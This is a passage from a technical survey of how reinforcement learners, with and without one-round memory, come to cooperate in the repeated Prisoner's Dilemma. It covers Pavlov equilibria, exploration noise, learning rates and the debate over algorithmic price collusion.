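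Like the transition learners, Q-learners that never explore don't learn that defection brings retaliation. Their estimates include later payoffs, so in principle they could reflect a punishment that comes a round after a defection. But Q(CC, D) falls because the copy defects in the same round. The entries for CD and DC never change, so here too Pavlov's defection in those states comes from the entries' initial values.

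### When Pavlov is an equilibrium

If the pair has never tried a lone defection, it is fair to ask whether Pavlov would survive one. A player who defects once from CC receives T and then P before the pair returns to CC, instead of R in both rounds. Cooperating is better when R + γR > T + γP, which gives

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) checked all sixteen one-round-memory rules in this way. They considered two players who take turns learning the best reply to the other's current strategy, and looked for rules that are the best reply to themselves. Always defect is a best reply to itself at every γ, Pavlov is under the condition above, and grim trigger is when γ > (T − R)/(T − P). Tit for tat is not, unless the payoffs and γ happen to satisfy an exact equality. After DC, two tit-for-tat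 players would take turns defecting, and a player who cooperated instead would do better.

The condition gives very different answers for the games in this literature.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Pavlov is an equilibrium if | Grim trigger is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 (the Q-learners here) | γ > 0.125 | γ > 0.11 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (the transition learners) | γ > 1 | γ > 0.5 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (a common choice) | γ > 1 | γ > 0.5 |

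Since γ is below 1, Pavlov is never an equilibrium in the last two games. The Q-learners' γ of 0.6 is well above the minimum they need. The condition is correct in the Q-learning paper's proposition on Pavlov, but the next sentence misprints it with T − P as the numerator, which would require γ above 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, write the same condition in terms of the cost c of cooperating and the benefit b to the other player, as γ > c/(b − c). Pavlov can therefore be an equilibrium only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The benefit is exactly twice the cost for the transition learners and nine times the cost for the Q-learners. They also prove that a rule is stable under Q-learning if each of its moves is strictly the best reply. In their simulations the learners reliably found Pavlov, whereas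 grim trigger became unstable at high γ and low exploration.

The next table follows a single defection against a Pavlov player at payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Round | Deviator's move | Pavlov player's move | Deviator's payoff | Payoff from cooperating throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The gain in round 1 and the loss in round 2 are both one point, but the loss is discounted by γ, so the net gain is 1 − γ, or 0.1 points at γ = 0.9.

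The best reply to Pavlov is to defect every round. The defector's payoff alternates between 4 and 2, for a discounted total of 30.5 at γ = 0.9, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. A best-responding player at any level of patience would therefore abandon Pavlov, the strategy that the transition learners settle on, although a very patient player would gain almost nothing by doing so.

This treats the transition learners' log-preferences as payoffs and adds a discount factor that their model doesn't have. Scaling the log-preferences up or down wouldn't change the conclusion, because it multiplies T − R and R − P by the same factor.

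Q-learners can also settle on Pavlov where it isn't an equilibrium. The proof without exploration uses R and P but not T, since neither player ever receives T. With payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, two copies that start from the values random play would produce reach Pavlov at any γ above zero, even though Pavlov isn't an equilibrium at any γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, Q(CC, C) approaches 30, while a lone defection would be worth 30.1, but the copies never learn this because they don't explore. A pair that explored could learn it, which is why the theorem with exploration needs Pavlov to be a fixed point.

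### The shared table

Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their analysis and say it is crucial to the proofs of both theorems. With separate tables, one player would usually try cooperating first, and its estimate of the value of cooperating from DD could fall before the other player was ready to cooperate too.

Exploration doesn't remove the advantage of sharing a table. The players make their exploratory moves independently but still use the same estimates, so any change of strategy happens to both in the same round. The authors cite earlier simulations in which learners with separate tables cooperated "most of the time", moving between several strategies but mostly playing Pavlov. They leave the proof for that case to future work because it would require analysing how much time the pair spends in each strategy instead of showing that it reaches one.

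## Independent Q-learners that remember one round

Two Q-learners with separate tables rarely change strategy in the same round, so the proof for a shared table doesn't cover them. They can still learn to cooperate, but how often they do depends on how noisy their learning is and how long they play. Studies that differ on these two points have reached very different conclusions.

### The first experiments

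Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paired Q-learners with tit for tat and with each other. The learners differed in how many past rounds they could see, whether they kept their Q-values in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. All of them learned the best reply to tit for tat. They had more trouble with each other, because each opponent was also changing and had no built-in rule for encouraging cooperation. Learners that had longer memories, used tables and explored for longer did best.

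Memory is useful even against tit for tat, because a player has to know its own last move to predict what tit for tat will do next. The best reply depends on the discount factor γ. By Usui and Ueda's formulas, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player should always cooperate if γ is above 2/3, alternate between defecting and cooperating if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always defect if γ is below 1/4. Tit for tat is a fixed strategy, so a Q-learner that explores enough can find the best reply.

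### Three equilibria

Usui and Ueda found three equilibria in which both players use the same rule: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one*, used computer algebra to also check pairs whose players use different rules, and found no further equilibria. They also analysed the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Pavlov is the only rule that can be an equilibrium in all three games.

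Once players explore, only Pavlov supports lasting cooperation, and grim trigger does little for it. If each player makes its lower-rated move 5% of the time, two grim trigger players leave CC with a probability of about 10% a round. They return only when both cooperate by accident, which has a probability of 1 in 400 a round, so they spend about 2.5% of the game in CC.

A Q-learner doesn't always find the best reply, even to a fixed opponent. Usui and Ueda had a Q-learner play against grim trigger at payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, with all Q-values starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. At γ = 0.2 the best reply is to always defect, but the learner settled on grim trigger. After its first defection from CC, the opponent never cooperated again, so the learner updated its estimate for that move only once. That update raised the estimate to about 1.2, but the move's true value is 6.25. When the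 opponent had a 1% chance of making the wrong move, the pair returned to CC often enough for the learner to find that defecting was better.

The equilibrium results also assume that the players take turns learning. According to *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Q-learning becomes this process when each update averages over an infinitely large batch of rounds. Real learners update at the same time, each from a limited number of rounds.

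### What averaging over batches does

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how much this limited experience matters. Their agents use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. A Q-learner adds the value of the best next move to its payoff, while Expected SARSA adds the average value of both next moves, weighted by how often the agent would make each. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = 0, with either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. Each agent makes its lower-rated move with probability ε/2.

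Barfuss and Meylahn compared three versions, which differ in how much information an update uses and how far it moves the estimates.

| Version of the learner | How often pairs reach Pavlov |
|---|---|
| Perfect information, learning rate of 1 | At most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs (4 of 256) |
| Perfect information, learning and exploration rates below 0.1 | Up to 40–50% of random starting tables |
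| Averages over a few thousand rounds | Over 80% of random starting tables |

An agent with perfect information and α = 1 switches immediately to its best reply. With a lower α, it keeps part of its old estimates, which makes Pavlov much easier to reach. Replacing perfect information with a limited sample further increases cooperation, roughly doubling how often the learners reach Pavlov.

In the sampled version, each agent keeps its strategy fixed for a batch of K rounds while it collects experience. It then averages that experience, moves its table towards the averages by a fraction α, and starts a new batch. At K = 1 this is ordinary learning after every round, and at infinite K it is learning from perfect information. The noise in the averages is proportional to 1/√K, as Geng and colleagues also derive, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. A lower α also smooths the estimates,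 but it does so by averaging across batches, between which the opponent may have changed strategy.

### How luck ends defection

One of these experiments shows how a small sample can lead a pair out of mutual defection. It uses K = 4,096, ε = 0.1, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2. Both players defect except when they explore, so each cooperates in 5% of rounds.

Both players cooperate by accident in one round out of 400, so each batch contains about ten rounds that start from CC. The agent cooperates in one in 20 of those rounds, or about once every two batches, so its estimate for cooperating from CC often rests on a single observation. The other player usually defects, which confirms the agent's low estimate.

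About once in 40 batches, though, both players happen to cooperate from CC. Each receives 1 point, while its estimate for that move was −0.14 on average. If this is the agent's only observation of the move in the batch, the learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate by about 0.34. The estimate for defecting from CC was only about 0.22 higher, so the agent now prefers to cooperate. Because both players cooperated in the same round, they often switch together from always defect to grim trigger, much as two copies with a shared table would.

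This couldn't happen with an infinite batch. The average would contain the lucky rounds in their true proportion, one for every 19 unlucky ones, so the estimate wouldn't change.

Grim trigger doesn't last either at these settings. An agent that cooperates after DD loses about 0.22 points, but there is a 5% chance that the other agent cooperates by accident. The pair then reaches CC, where it typically stays for ten rounds. That chance is worth about 0.41 points, so the agents have reason to start cooperating after DD, as Pavlov does. By the same calculation, they also have reason to cooperate after CD and DC, so they could move to strategies other than Pavlov. In the simulations, the shares of pairs at always defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share at Pavlov kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Pavlov is simply harder to dislodge by chance.

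They repeated the runs with many settings and measured the outcome after two million rounds. Pairs cooperated little with ε at 0.3 and took longer to reach cooperation with ε at 0.03. Higher learning rates led to cooperation sooner, but sometimes to less of it. Pairs that learned in batches of a few thousand rounds reached cooperation about ten times sooner than pairs that learned after every round, which took around a million rounds.

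Barfuss and Meylahn conclude that Sandholm and Crites probably ran their games for too few rounds and with too little exploration to see much cooperation between two learners. This reading is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the 1996 experiments for longer.

### Players that never settle

Chance can move a pair of learners out of cooperation as well as out of defection, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time a pair spends cooperating. They study ordinary Q-learners that update after every round, with constant learning and exploration rates.

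In most earlier studies of pricing algorithms, exploration fades until play settles, and researchers record the result. Critics have argued that the cooperation in those studies is a by-product of the fading. Firms in changing markets also have a practical reason to keep their software exploring. Two players that never stop exploring keep moving among the 256 possible strategy pairs, so the harm to customers depends on how much of the time prices are high.

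Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the players keep returning to every strategy pair in which each rule is the best reply to some rule. In the proof, two exploring players can by chance produce any finite sequence of moves, including one that looks like a long game against a particular opponent. A player that sees such a sequence learns the best reply to that opponent. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time spent at each strategy pair also approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on how the players started.

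The proof covers only extremely slow learners. At the payoffs and discount factors in the main simulations, its formula for a "small enough" learning rate requires α below 0.00002, while the simulated players have rates between 0.1 and 0.2. The evidence for learners at realistic rates comes from the simulations.

### The smallest gap

To predict which strategy the learners play more of the time, Meylahn and Schäfer use the rule that the previous section applied to two copies. The smaller the gap between the Q-values of the two moves in a state, the more easily chance can reverse their order. How secure a strategy is therefore depends on the state where this gap is smallest.

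For example, with Usui and Ueda's payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, a pair that doesn't explore has these Q-values:

| Strategy | State | Cooperate | Defect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | CC or DD | 40.0 | 39.3 | 0.7 |
| Pavlov | CD or DC | 33.3 | 37.0 | 3.7 |
| Always defect | Any | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Pavlov is an equilibrium, and its payoff is four times that of always defect. But its smallest gap is 0.7, compared with 1.0 for always defect, so chance should disrupt it more easily. The rule therefore predicts that a pair will spend more time defecting.

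Exploration changes the gaps. Write x for ε/2, the chance that a player makes its lower-rated move. In a pair that always defects, cooperating once loses P − S if the other player defects and T − R if it cooperates by accident. It has no later effect because the other player will go on defecting. The gap is therefore

(1 − x)(P − S) + x(T − R)

For a pair playing Pavlov, cooperating from CC or DD has an immediate cost of

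(1 − x)(T − R) + x(P − S)

The benefit comes a round later. If the two moves match, Pavlov players cooperate in the next round, and if the moves differ, both defect. Cooperating raises the chance of a match from x to 1 − x, an increase of 1 − ε. A match is worth

M = (1 − x)(R − P) − x(T − S)

more than a mismatch. The gap for Pavlov is γ(1 − ε)M minus the immediate cost. It is larger than the gap for always defect when

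γ > [(T − R) + (P − S)] / [(1 − ε)M]

The right-hand side is the *critical discount factor*. Meylahn and Schäfer write it in a different but equivalent form.

For T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, M is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.615, and the critical discount factor is 0.3/(0.9 × 0.615) ≈ 0.54. At γ = 0.65, the smallest gap is 0.16 for Pavlov and 0.11 for always defect, so the rule predicts that cooperation dominates. At γ = 0.5, Pavlov's smallest gap is 0.08, and the rule predicts that defection dominates. The next table shows how the critical discount factor rises with exploration at the same payoffs.

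| ε | Pavlov is an equilibrium if γ is above | Pavlov is more stable than always defect if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

If cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, and neither player explores, Pavlov dominates only when the discount factor γ is above 2c/(b − c). Since γ can't reach 1, the benefit has to be more than three times the cost, while twice the cost is enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium. The critical value of γ is 2 at payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which the transition learners use, and 1.5 at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The rule therefore favours always defect in both games, however patient the players are.

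The rule compares only the sizes of the gaps, but how easily a strategy breaks down also depends on the size of the fluctuations. Meylahn and Schäfer justify leaving out the fluctuations by noting that the players explore at the same rate whatever strategy they follow. They acknowledge that the fluctuations also depend on the payoffs, which differ between a cooperating pair and a defecting one.

### How well the rule predicts

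Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 settings, with T fixed at 1 and S at 0. The settings combined 380 pairs of values for R and P, four discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, and learning and exploration rates each set to 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. For each setting they ran ten games of 200 million rounds. One game started with all Q-values at their highest, one with all at their lowest, one with the Q-values of each of the three equilibria, and five with random tables.

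Both players used the same one of five strategies (always defect, grim trigger, Pavlov, always cooperate or lose-shift) about 90% of the time when α and ε were both 0.1, and 77% of the time when both were 0.2. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. Always cooperate and lose-shift appeared mostly where R was close to T, so that a player gained little by defecting against a cooperator.

They scored the predictions with the *macro F1 score*. For each of the two answers, "cooperation dominates" and "defection dominates", it combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that the rule found, then averages the two results. A perfect rule scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The critical discount factor scored between 0.85 and 0.95 overall, and moving the boundary in any direction lowered the score.

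The score depends on what counts as cooperation.

| Cooperation dominates if | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Pavlov, always cooperate and lose-shift take more than half of the time spent in the five pairings | About 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Mutual defection takes less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation takes at least half of all rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation is more than half as common as between two Pavlov players | 0.7 to 0.9 |

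Requiring mutual cooperation in half of all rounds is a strict test for players who explore this much. At ε = 0.2, two players who always kept Pavlov as their strategy would both cooperate in only about 67% of rounds, so a pair would need to play Pavlov about three quarters of the time to pass. Near the boundary, pairs also spend many rounds in CD and DC, with each player exploiting the other about equally often.

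Two lose-shift players, whom the first definition counts as cooperative, defect together in half of their rounds. The rule is therefore good at predicting when players no longer defect in most rounds, but much worse at predicting when they cooperate in most rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer interpret their results the same way, and add that frequent cooperation isn't yet collusion, since firms would also need a reason to choose such an algorithm.

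### The learning rate and the time to the long-run mix

The learning rate α doesn't appear in the formula for the critical discount factor. A Q-learner's estimates stop drifting when its average error is zero, and α only multiplies that error, so the Q-values at each equilibrium are the same for fast and slow learners. In the simulations, the score was nearly the same at learning rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

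α does change how long the players take to reach their long-run mix of strategies. With a constant rate, an estimate of a noisy quantity fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)) times that of the noise, which is 23% at α = 0.1 and 7% at α = 0.01. If the gap protecting a strategy is 30% of the noise's standard deviation, a normally distributed estimate would be far enough off to reverse the order of the actions about 10% of the time at α = 0.1 and about 0.001% of the time at α = 0.01. Slow learners can therefore spend an enormous number of rounds in whichever strategy they reach first.

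Meylahn and Schäfer mapped this effect over 2,000 combinations of α, ε and γ. They counted a setting as having reached its long-run mix if, after 200 million rounds, the share of time spent in each of the five pairings differed by less than five percentage points between any two of the ten starts. The exploration rate needed to meet this criterion was roughly proportional to γ/α, so halving the learning rate α about doubled it. At γ = 0.85 the boundary between settings that met the criterion and those that didn't became blurred, and some pairs kept switching between long spells in different strategies.

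For this reason, the main simulations use only learning and exploration rates of 0.1 or more. The score fell to 0.85 when both rates were 0.05, and to 0.82 when both were 0.025. The rule hadn't changed, but 200 million rounds were no longer enough to remove the effect of the players' starting point.

In theory, α should also affect how unevenly the pair divides its time between strategies in the long run. Geng and colleagues studied a pair with a shared table in a one-shot Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The rate at which the pair switches between them falls exponentially as the batch size grows, and halving α should work much like doubling the batch. Suppose one strategy lasts 1,000 rounds on average and the other 100, so the pair spends 91% of its time in the first. Because these durations grow exponentially with batch size, halving α would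 roughly square them, to 1,000,000 and 10,000 rounds, and raise the share to 99%. Slower learning would then increase the share of whichever strategy already lasted longer, but observing the new mix would take about a thousand times as many rounds.

### Why other studies favour slow learners

Other researchers have found that α strongly affects cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a diagram of how much two Q-learners cooperate at each combination of α and γ, with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2 and ε = 0.01. The players cooperate a lot when α is small and γ is large, a little when both are small, and not at all when α is large. The Pavlov strategy sustains the cooperation.

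At these payoffs, the critical discount factor is about 0.41 whatever the learning rate. The diagram also shows that patient players can cooperate, but it shows defection among fast learners where the rule predicts Pavlov. Part of this disagreement would probably remain however long the runs were. Meylahn and Schäfer tested their rule only at learning rates up to 0.2. At a rate near 1, a Q-value reflects little more than the last outcome, so a single accident can overturn a strategy and no pair stays close to an equilibrium for long.

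The results for slow learners are more likely to depend on the length of the run. With ε at 0.01, two players who always defect cooperate by accident in the same round once every 40,000 rounds on average, and with a low α each accident changes little. By Meylahn and Schäfer's scaling, such a pair would take far longer than 200 million rounds to reach its long-run mix. The results of any shorter run mainly reflect what the pair learned from its starting values.

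Unfinished learning may also help explain the cooperation among slow, impatient players. When γ is below about 0.2, Pavlov isn't an equilibrium at these payoffs, so players who had found their best replies would not keep using it.

Research on larger populations has found a similar pattern. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing its four neighbours. An agent whose neighbours have good reputations gives more weight to their payoffs when it learns, rather like the empathetic agents of Albarracin and colleagues. Cooperation emerged only at small α and large γ. They explain that fast learners overwrite their past experience and settle too early for a short-term gain.

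They averaged each outcome over 10,000 steps, after a period long enough for the population to look steady. But near the temptation at which cooperation collapses, some runs with identical settings ended in full defection and others with about 80% of agents cooperating. At a slightly lower temptation, the population fell into near-total defection and recovered only after around 100,000 steps. By Meylahn and Schäfer's test, a system hasn't reached its long-run mix if its outcome still depends on how it started. The starting Q-values were also optimistic, as in the proof for a shared table, because they lay between 0 and 1 while mutual defection is worth 0.

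Fast learners can cooperate if the reward favours cooperation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, set both α and γ to 0.8 in their main simulations, on a grid of 40,000 agents. Each agent's reward combines its payoff with its own reputation, which rises when it cooperates. Nearly all agents cooperated when reputation had a heavy weight, and about 60% did when it had an intermediate weight. The starting mix of strategies did not affect the final level of cooperation. In this model, cooperating raises an agent's reward almost at once, so the agent doesn't depend on a fragile estimate of what will happen in later rounds.

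These studies ran for very different lengths of time, and they measured different things.

| Study | Players | Length of the run | Measure of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barfuss and Meylahn, batches | 2 | 2 million rounds | Share of pairs at Pavlov at the end |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | 2 | 200 million rounds | Share of time in each strategy or state |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10,000 on a grid | Until steady, then 10,000 steps | Average share of cooperators |
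| Li and colleagues | 40,000 on a grid | 100,000 steps | Average share of cooperators in the last 5,000 |

The relevant run length depends on the application. A petrol station that changed its price once a minute would need 380 years to play 200 million rounds, but only ten weeks to play 100,000. For such a firm, the choice of learning rate could matter more than the long-run mix, because the software would be replaced long before its starting values stopped affecting its behaviour. Barfuss and Meylahn likewise advise designers and regulators to consider how quickly algorithms learn to cooperate as well as whether they do.

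## Q-learners without memory

A memoryless Q-learner has only two Q-values, one for each move, while a Q-learner that remembers the last round has eight. Because it can't base its move on the last round, it can't learn to punish a defection by defecting, as Pavlov does and a Q-learner with memory can. Defecting always earns a higher payoff, whatever the other player does, yet two memoryless learners often cooperate for long stretches.

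*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how this happens. It uses Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs (T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g), so a player gives up 2 − g by cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the simulations, α is 0.05, γ is 0.9, and each learner picks a move at random with probability ε = 0.1, so it makes its lower-rated move with probability ε/2. Pairs mostly defected when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with short spells of joint defection at irregular intervals.

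### The averaged equations

The learner uses the ordinary Q-learning update without the states, so each round changes only the Q-value of the move it made. Chance affects every step, which makes the path of two learners hard to analyse. Banchio and Mantegazza shrink the updates and speed up the rounds in proportion. They prove that the path then approaches a smooth one, along which each Q-value changes at its average rate. Write x for ε/2. When both learners favour cooperation, the rates are

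Q(C): α(1 − x) × [ 2g − xg − (1 − γ)Q(C) ]

Q(D): αx × [ 2 + g − xg + γQ(C) − Q(D) ]

When both favour defection, they are

Q(D): α(1 − x) × [ 2 + xg − (1 − γ)Q(D) ]

Q(C): αx × [ g + xg + γQ(D) − Q(C) ]

Each bracket is the average error for one move, and the factor in front of it includes the probability that the learner makes that move. At ε = 0.1, a learner updates the value of its favoured move in 95% of rounds and that of the other move in 5%.

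Banchio and Mantegazza assume that the learners start with equal Q-values, which then stay equal along the smooth path. Such a pair can come to rest in mutual defection. If ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), it can also come to rest where Q(C) and Q(D) are equal, depending on the starting values. (In two places the paper states this condition backwards, but the formula for the rest point has a solution only below the threshold.)

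The uneven updating keeps the pair at that point. While both favour cooperation, Q(D) slowly gains on Q(C), because each learner occasionally tries defecting and gets a higher reward. Once both favour defection, they mostly defect against each other and Q(D) drops quickly. Q(C) hardly changes, because they rarely cooperate, so it soon becomes the higher value again. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the return to cooperation is, by the equations, about 134 times faster than the drift away from it, so the learners favour cooperation about 99% of the time.

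| g | Cooperative rest point exists if ε is below | Time favouring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

### One cycle in numbers

The arithmetic is simplest with γ = 0, when each Q-value is a running estimate of the payoff in a single round. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Learners A and B use α = 0.1 and both start with Q(C) = 3.60 and Q(D) = 3.50. In round 1, A explores.

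| Round | A's move | B's move | A's Q(C) and Q(D) afterwards | B's Q(C) and Q(D) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect (exploring) | Cooperate | 3.60, 3.53 | 3.42, 3.50 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 3.42, 3.53 | 3.42, 3.53 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 3.42, 3.38 | 3.42, 3.38 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.44, 3.38 | 3.44, 3.38 |

B defects in round 2 only because it has lowered its estimate of the payoff from cooperating, although the move resembles retaliation. After round 2, each learner has defected once against a cooperator and cooperated once against a defector, so their estimates are identical. In round 3 both learn that defecting now yields 2, and they return to cooperation at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The learners explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on both moves.

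From round 4 on, Q(C) rises back towards 3.60. Q(D) stays at 3.38 until the learner explores again. Two explorations, which take about 40 rounds on average, raise Q(D) to 3.46. A slip by the other player would then lower Q(C) to 3.42, below Q(D), and start the sequence again.

The learners' Q-values rarely match exactly. When they start out different, the averaged equations produce chaotic paths, but Banchio and Mantegazza find that these paths stay around a similar point, where the two moves have nearly equal values.

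### Equal rates for both moves

Exploration determines how fast a learner updates one move compared with the other. Banchio and Mantegazza define a move's *relative learning rate* as its share of the total updating speed. For the Q-learner above, this is 1 − ε/2 for the favoured move and ε/2 for the other. They prove that in any Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical learners with equal starting values have a cooperative rest point for some range of uneven rates. This holds for a broad class of algorithms, provided they update every move by the same formula except for its rate. The theorem doesn't show that every uneven set of rates leads to cooperation.

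If the relative rates are equal, a learner always ends up favouring the dominant move, whatever algorithm the other player uses. One way to equalize them is to update both Q-values every round, using for the move not played the payoff it would have earned against the opponent's actual move. In round 3 of the example, the learners would then also lower Q(C), from 3.42 to 3.26. Q(C) would stay below Q(D), which falls to 3.38, so neither learner would return to cooperation. The payoff from defecting is 0.2 higher whatever the other player does, so every such update moves the gap between the two values closer to 0.2 in favour of defection.

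The theorem explains an earlier result by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Their simulated sellers charged high prices when they updated only the estimated value of the price they had chosen, and competitive prices when they updated the values of all prices. To update them all, a seller has to know what it would have sold at every other price.

The ordinary learning rate α multiplies all the equations equally, so in the averaged model it changes only how fast the system evolves. This result relies on vanishingly small updates.

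### When exploration fades to nothing

Other researchers have kept α fixed and let exploration shrink towards zero. They call a state *stochastically stable* if the pair still spends a positive share of its time there in that limit.

Without exploration, a pair can stay forever in mutual cooperation or in mutual defection. With rare exploration, the outcome depends on which is harder to leave. Suppose both learners defect and have already learned that cooperating alone yields S. If one of them explores and cooperates, it gets S again and its Q(C) stays the same, so Q(C) can rise only if both cooperate in the same round. Mutual cooperation can break down through deviations by one learner at a time, as in the example. Single deviations are about 400 times as common as joint ones at ε = 0.01, and about 40,000 times as common at ε = 0.0001. As ε approaches zero, the pair therefore spends nearly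 all its time defecting.

*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024; first circulated as a working paper in 2021) characterized these limits for learners with γ = 0. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) extended the result on defection to any γ below 1 and to a wider class of games that includes price competition and auctions.

Cooperation can survive under *logit* exploration, the rule by which Demekas and colleagues' noisy agents choose, because slips become rarer as the gap between the two Q-values grows. A large enough gap can then make cooperation harder to leave than defection. At its most secure, cooperation ends when one player slips across a gap of R − P. To leave defection, both players have to slip together, possibly several times, while Q(C) rises from S to P. Cooperation survives in Dolgopolov's analysis if

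2 × (sum of the gaps P − Q(C) before each joint slip) < R − P

A fast learner needs only one joint slip, so the condition becomes R − P > 2(P − S). If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, this means that b must exceed 3c, the same threshold that Meylahn and Schäfer's rule gives for very patient learners with memory. T plays no part. The formula gives these results for three sets of payoffs:

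| Payoffs T, R, P, S | What survives with logit exploration |
|---|---|
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | Cooperation if α is above about 0.016, otherwise defection |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Either one if α is at least 1/3, otherwise defection |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Defection at every α |

A low α makes defection more secure because the players need a longer run of joint slips to leave it. Dolgopolov proves that in any Prisoner's Dilemma, a low enough α leaves only defection. Only one of the two learners needs to be that slow. A designer who wanted the algorithms to collude would therefore choose the highest learning rate and try to match the other player's exploration rate.

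### How long cooperation lasts

The results for vanishing exploration don't show how soon defection takes over. Xu and Zhao find that the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as γ rises. An update adds γ times the learner's highest Q-value to the payoff, which can raise the estimate of a bad move. Suppose Q(D) is 30, Q(C) is 25 and γ is 0.9. A learner that cooperates alone gets 1.8, the lowest payoff, but its target is 1.8 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.8, so Q(C) rises. Exploration therefore keeps undoing progress towards defection.

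The time to defection also rises sharply with g, because a learner gains less by defecting. The effect of α depends on the payoffs. At g = 1.4 and γ = 0.99, learners with a higher α always reach defection sooner. At g = 1.6, lowering α first delays defection, then speeds it up, then delays it again. A lower α makes each step towards defection smaller, but it also inflates the estimated values of bad moves less.

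Xu and Zhao's simulated learners can also behave very differently from the averaged equations. According to the equations, less exploration should produce more cooperation, over a wider range of g. When Xu and Zhao cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation instead became rarer at moderate g and appeared only from about g = 1.6. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 should have brought the learners closer to the equations, but cooperation then needed a g of about 1.8. Xu and Zhao attribute the difference to the equations' assumption that learners have equal Q-values. In the simulations, learners explore at different times, so their Q-values diverge, and once they fall into secure defection, they rarely get out.

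These findings are compatible with long spells of cooperation at ordinary exploration rates, but they are evidence against treating the cooperative rest point as permanent. They also show that its dependence on ε isn't reliable when exploration is very rare.

### Choosing an exploration rate

Firms that use such algorithms can set ε themselves. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models this as a game in which two players each choose an exploration rate and then receive the long-run average payoff of their learners. In every equilibrium without randomized choices, both players earn more than they would from mutual defection.

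The proof relies on the option of never exploring. If A never explores and B does, B eventually defects enough times in a row to push A's Q(C) below the value of mutual defection. A then defects forever, and B learns to defect too but still cooperates by accident when it explores. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 for B, A averages 2.09 and B 1.99, compared with 2 for mutual defection. If neither explores, some random starting values lead to permanent cooperation, so both expect more than 2. Since a player can always expect more than 2 by setting ε to zero, both must expect more than 2 in any equilibrium.

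Conjeaud's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, also produced equilibria in which both players explore more than would be best for them jointly. A learner that explores more finds out sooner that defection gives a higher payoff, and it exploits the other player until that player also defects. Each player therefore has a reason to raise its own ε, but doing so shortens the spells of cooperation, and raising it too far ends them. Coupling was also less likely when the two exploration rates were very different, and Conjeaud detected none when g was below 1.4.

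### Genuine or spurious collusion

Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls high prices *spurious* when algorithms reach them even though collusion is impossible by design or can't be an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms merely fail to find a profitable price cut. By this definition, memoryless learners collude spuriously.

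Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is nonetheless a form of collusion. An outsider couldn't distinguish its results from those of a cartel whose members punish one another but can't observe each other perfectly. The mechanism doesn't require monitoring or intent to collude, and a law that targets punishment schemes would miss it.

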